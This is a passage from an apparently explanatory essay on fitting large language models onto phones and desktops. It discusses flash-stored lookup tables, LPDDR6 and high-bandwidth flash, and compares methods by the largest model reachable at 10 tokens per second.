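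Huang and Liu (2026), in *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines*, moved DeepSeek's 203-gigabyte tables from a server's DRAM to four flash-based solid-state drives. The time per token rose by at most 1.4%. Each token needs only 48 rows of 264 bytes, or less than 13 kilobytes.

Two layers use the tables, one near the beginning of the model and one about a third of the way through. With 128 users, the drives took 2 to 4 milliseconds to deliver the rows, which was fast enough for the later layer because it doesn't need them for 9.3 milliseconds. The early layer needs its rows after 0.3 milliseconds, so Huang and Liu kept recently used rows in the graphics processors' own memory. A cache with about 0.25% of a table's rows supplied 74% of the lookups when the model worked as a coding agent, but only 35% in ordinary chats.

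A phone should have an easier task, since it serves one user and generates text slowly. If all 48 rows are on different flash pages, it has to read 197 kilobytes per token. Even if the phone did these reads one after another at 0.1 milliseconds each, they would take about 5 of the 100 milliseconds it has for each token at 10 tokens per second. This is a calculation, because Huang and Liu tested only larger machines.

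The tables could also help owners of small desktops. Huang and Liu cite developers' reports that models with these tables fail to load on 128-gigabyte machines when the tables have to stay in memory. They had the same problem with Alibaba's model on NVIDIA's DGX Spark.

A parameter in a table is probably worth less than one elsewhere in the model. A lookup in DeepSeek's tables depends only on the last two, three or four tokens, which is enough for names and set phrases but not for a fact that depends on a whole question. Storing the tables' numbers in fewer bits would let more rows fit in flash, and *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies tables with two bits per number. The paper notes that errors in a fetched row can carry into later layers.

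Engram uses more storage to reduce calculation, as Cannell says the brain does, but only for a small part of a model's work.

### Faster DRAM and faster flash

Future hardware could make some of these methods unnecessary. The table compares the kinds of memory in current phones with three that Kundu and colleagues considered. As before, the power figures assume 4 picojoules per bit, which may be too high for new kinds of DRAM and too low for flash.

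| Memory | Bandwidth | Delay | Power at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current phone DRAM | 80 GB/s | up to 0.1 microseconds | 2.6 W |
| LPDDR6 | 173 GB/s | 0.1 microseconds | 5.5 W |
| Stacked LPDDR6 | 520 GB/s | 0.1 microseconds | 17 W |
| Current phone flash | 5 GB/s | tens of microseconds | 0.2 W |
| High-bandwidth flash | 16 to 512 GB/s | 2 to 100 microseconds | 0.5 to 16 W |

LPDDR6 is the next generation of phone memory. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published its specification in July 2025. LPDDR6 is about twice as fast as the DRAM in a typical high-end phone, but a phone could hold a larger model only if its maker also installed more memory.

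Stacking several memory chips, or giving them a wider connection to the processor, would raise bandwidth further. Samsung plans to release memory with a wider connection in 2028. Heat is the main obstacle. A phone can shed 4 watts, so reading 520 gigabytes per second would require memory that uses about 1 picojoule per bit, a quarter of the figure assumed here.

High-bandwidth flash increases both capacity and bandwidth. A flash chip consists of sections called planes, which can read data at the same time. High-bandwidth flash has many more and smaller planes than ordinary flash, so it delivers much more data per second but stores less in the same space. Ma and Patterson expect it to hold about ten times as much as the stacked DRAM in data centers at a similar bandwidth. SanDisk is developing it for data centers. In August 2025, the company said it expected to deliver the first samples in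 the second half of 2026, with the first AI devices using it to follow in early 2027.

Kundu and colleagues simulated a phone-like device with high-bandwidth flash. The model had 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 26 gigabytes. They targeted 10 tokens per second, which they consider the minimum for interactive use, and assumed prompts and answers of 200 tokens.

With LPDDR6 and everything in flash, the device reached only about 5.5 tokens per second, however fast the flash was, because all the data passed through the slower DRAM on its way to the processor. With DRAM three times as fast, it reached about 8.9. It passed the target, reaching about 12.5, only when the key-value cache and other intermediate results stayed in DRAM and the flash delivered 512 gigabytes per second after a delay of 10 microseconds. Keeping the cache in DRAM would also spare the flash from wear.

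The simple decoding formula is too optimistic here. It gives 20 tokens per second for 26 gigabytes at 520 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.5 in the simulation. Part of the reason is the 10-microsecond delay, during which such fast flash could have delivered 5 megabytes. The device therefore loses a lot of time unless it reads large blocks or requests data early.

These requirements are also higher than a 13-billion-parameter model needs. At 4 bits, it would take up 6.5 gigabytes and, by the formula, need only 65 gigabytes per second. The simulation is a better guide to a 4-bit model with 52 billion parameters, which takes up the same 26 gigabytes. The study also does not consider heat. Reading 26 gigabytes 12.5 times a second would use about 10 watts, so a phone could do it only in short bursts.

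### The largest model at 10 tokens per second

To compare how large a model each method would let a phone run at 10 tokens per second, suppose the phone has 4.8 gigabytes of DRAM for parameters and 200 gigabytes of free flash, and reads DRAM at 80 gigabytes per second and flash at 5. Assume also that each parameter takes 4 bits, the text is short, and the phone reads flash while it calculates. In the 100 milliseconds available for each token, it can read 0.5 gigabytes from flash, or 1 billion parameters.

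| Method | Main limit | Largest model | Fewer parameters than 100 trillion by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model in DRAM | DRAM capacity | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| Dense model, partly in flash | Flash bandwidth | 11 billion | 9,000 |
| The same, with speculative decoding | Flash bandwidth | 11 billion | 9,000 |
| Predicting active neurons | DRAM capacity | 17 billion | 5,700 |
| Dense model in high-bandwidth flash | Heat | 26 billion | 3,900 |
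| New experts for every token | Flash capacity | 400 billion | 250 |
| New experts every 32 tokens | Flash capacity | 400 billion | 250 |
| Model in DRAM with a lookup table in flash | Flash capacity | 410 billion | 240 |

Reading part of a dense model from flash adds only a billion parameters. Speculative decoding could triple that, but the draft model takes up about 0.9 gigabytes of DRAM, which cancels most of the gain. The speeds Wang and colleagues measured are also well below 10 tokens per second.

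The figure for predicting neurons assumes that half the parameters are in feed-forward layers and that each token needs a tenth of those. The other half of the parameters has to stay in DRAM. High-bandwidth flash is limited to the 128 gigabytes per second that a phone could read on 4.1 watts, and the delay would lower that rate further.

The three largest figures are limits set by storage and speed, and don't measure how well such a model would work. If every token needed new experts, the phone could load at most 1 billion new parameters per token, and only by reading its flash at full speed. Shams's program reached about a fifth of that speed.

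Changing experts every 32 tokens is much less demanding. Replacing all 4.8 gigabytes in DRAM takes about a second, and reading them 32 times takes another 1.9 seconds, so the phone could generate 11 tokens per second even without loading and calculating at the same time. But Apple's model has only 20 billion parameters and relies heavily on shared experts. Nobody has shown that a model 20 times as large would work well if it kept the same experts for that long.

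More flash would raise all three of these limits. A phone with two terabytes of flash for parameters could store 8 trillion of them at 2 bits each, about a twelfth of the usual count of 100 trillion synapses in the brain. Storing one parameter for every synapse would take 25 terabytes, even at 2 bits each.

A model of this kind would also use its parameters about as rarely as the brain uses its synapses. If it used 10 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token and generated 10 tokens per second, it would use the average parameter once every four seconds. Carlsmith estimates that the average synapse receives one signal every one to ten seconds. A dense model running at the same speed uses every parameter ten times a second.
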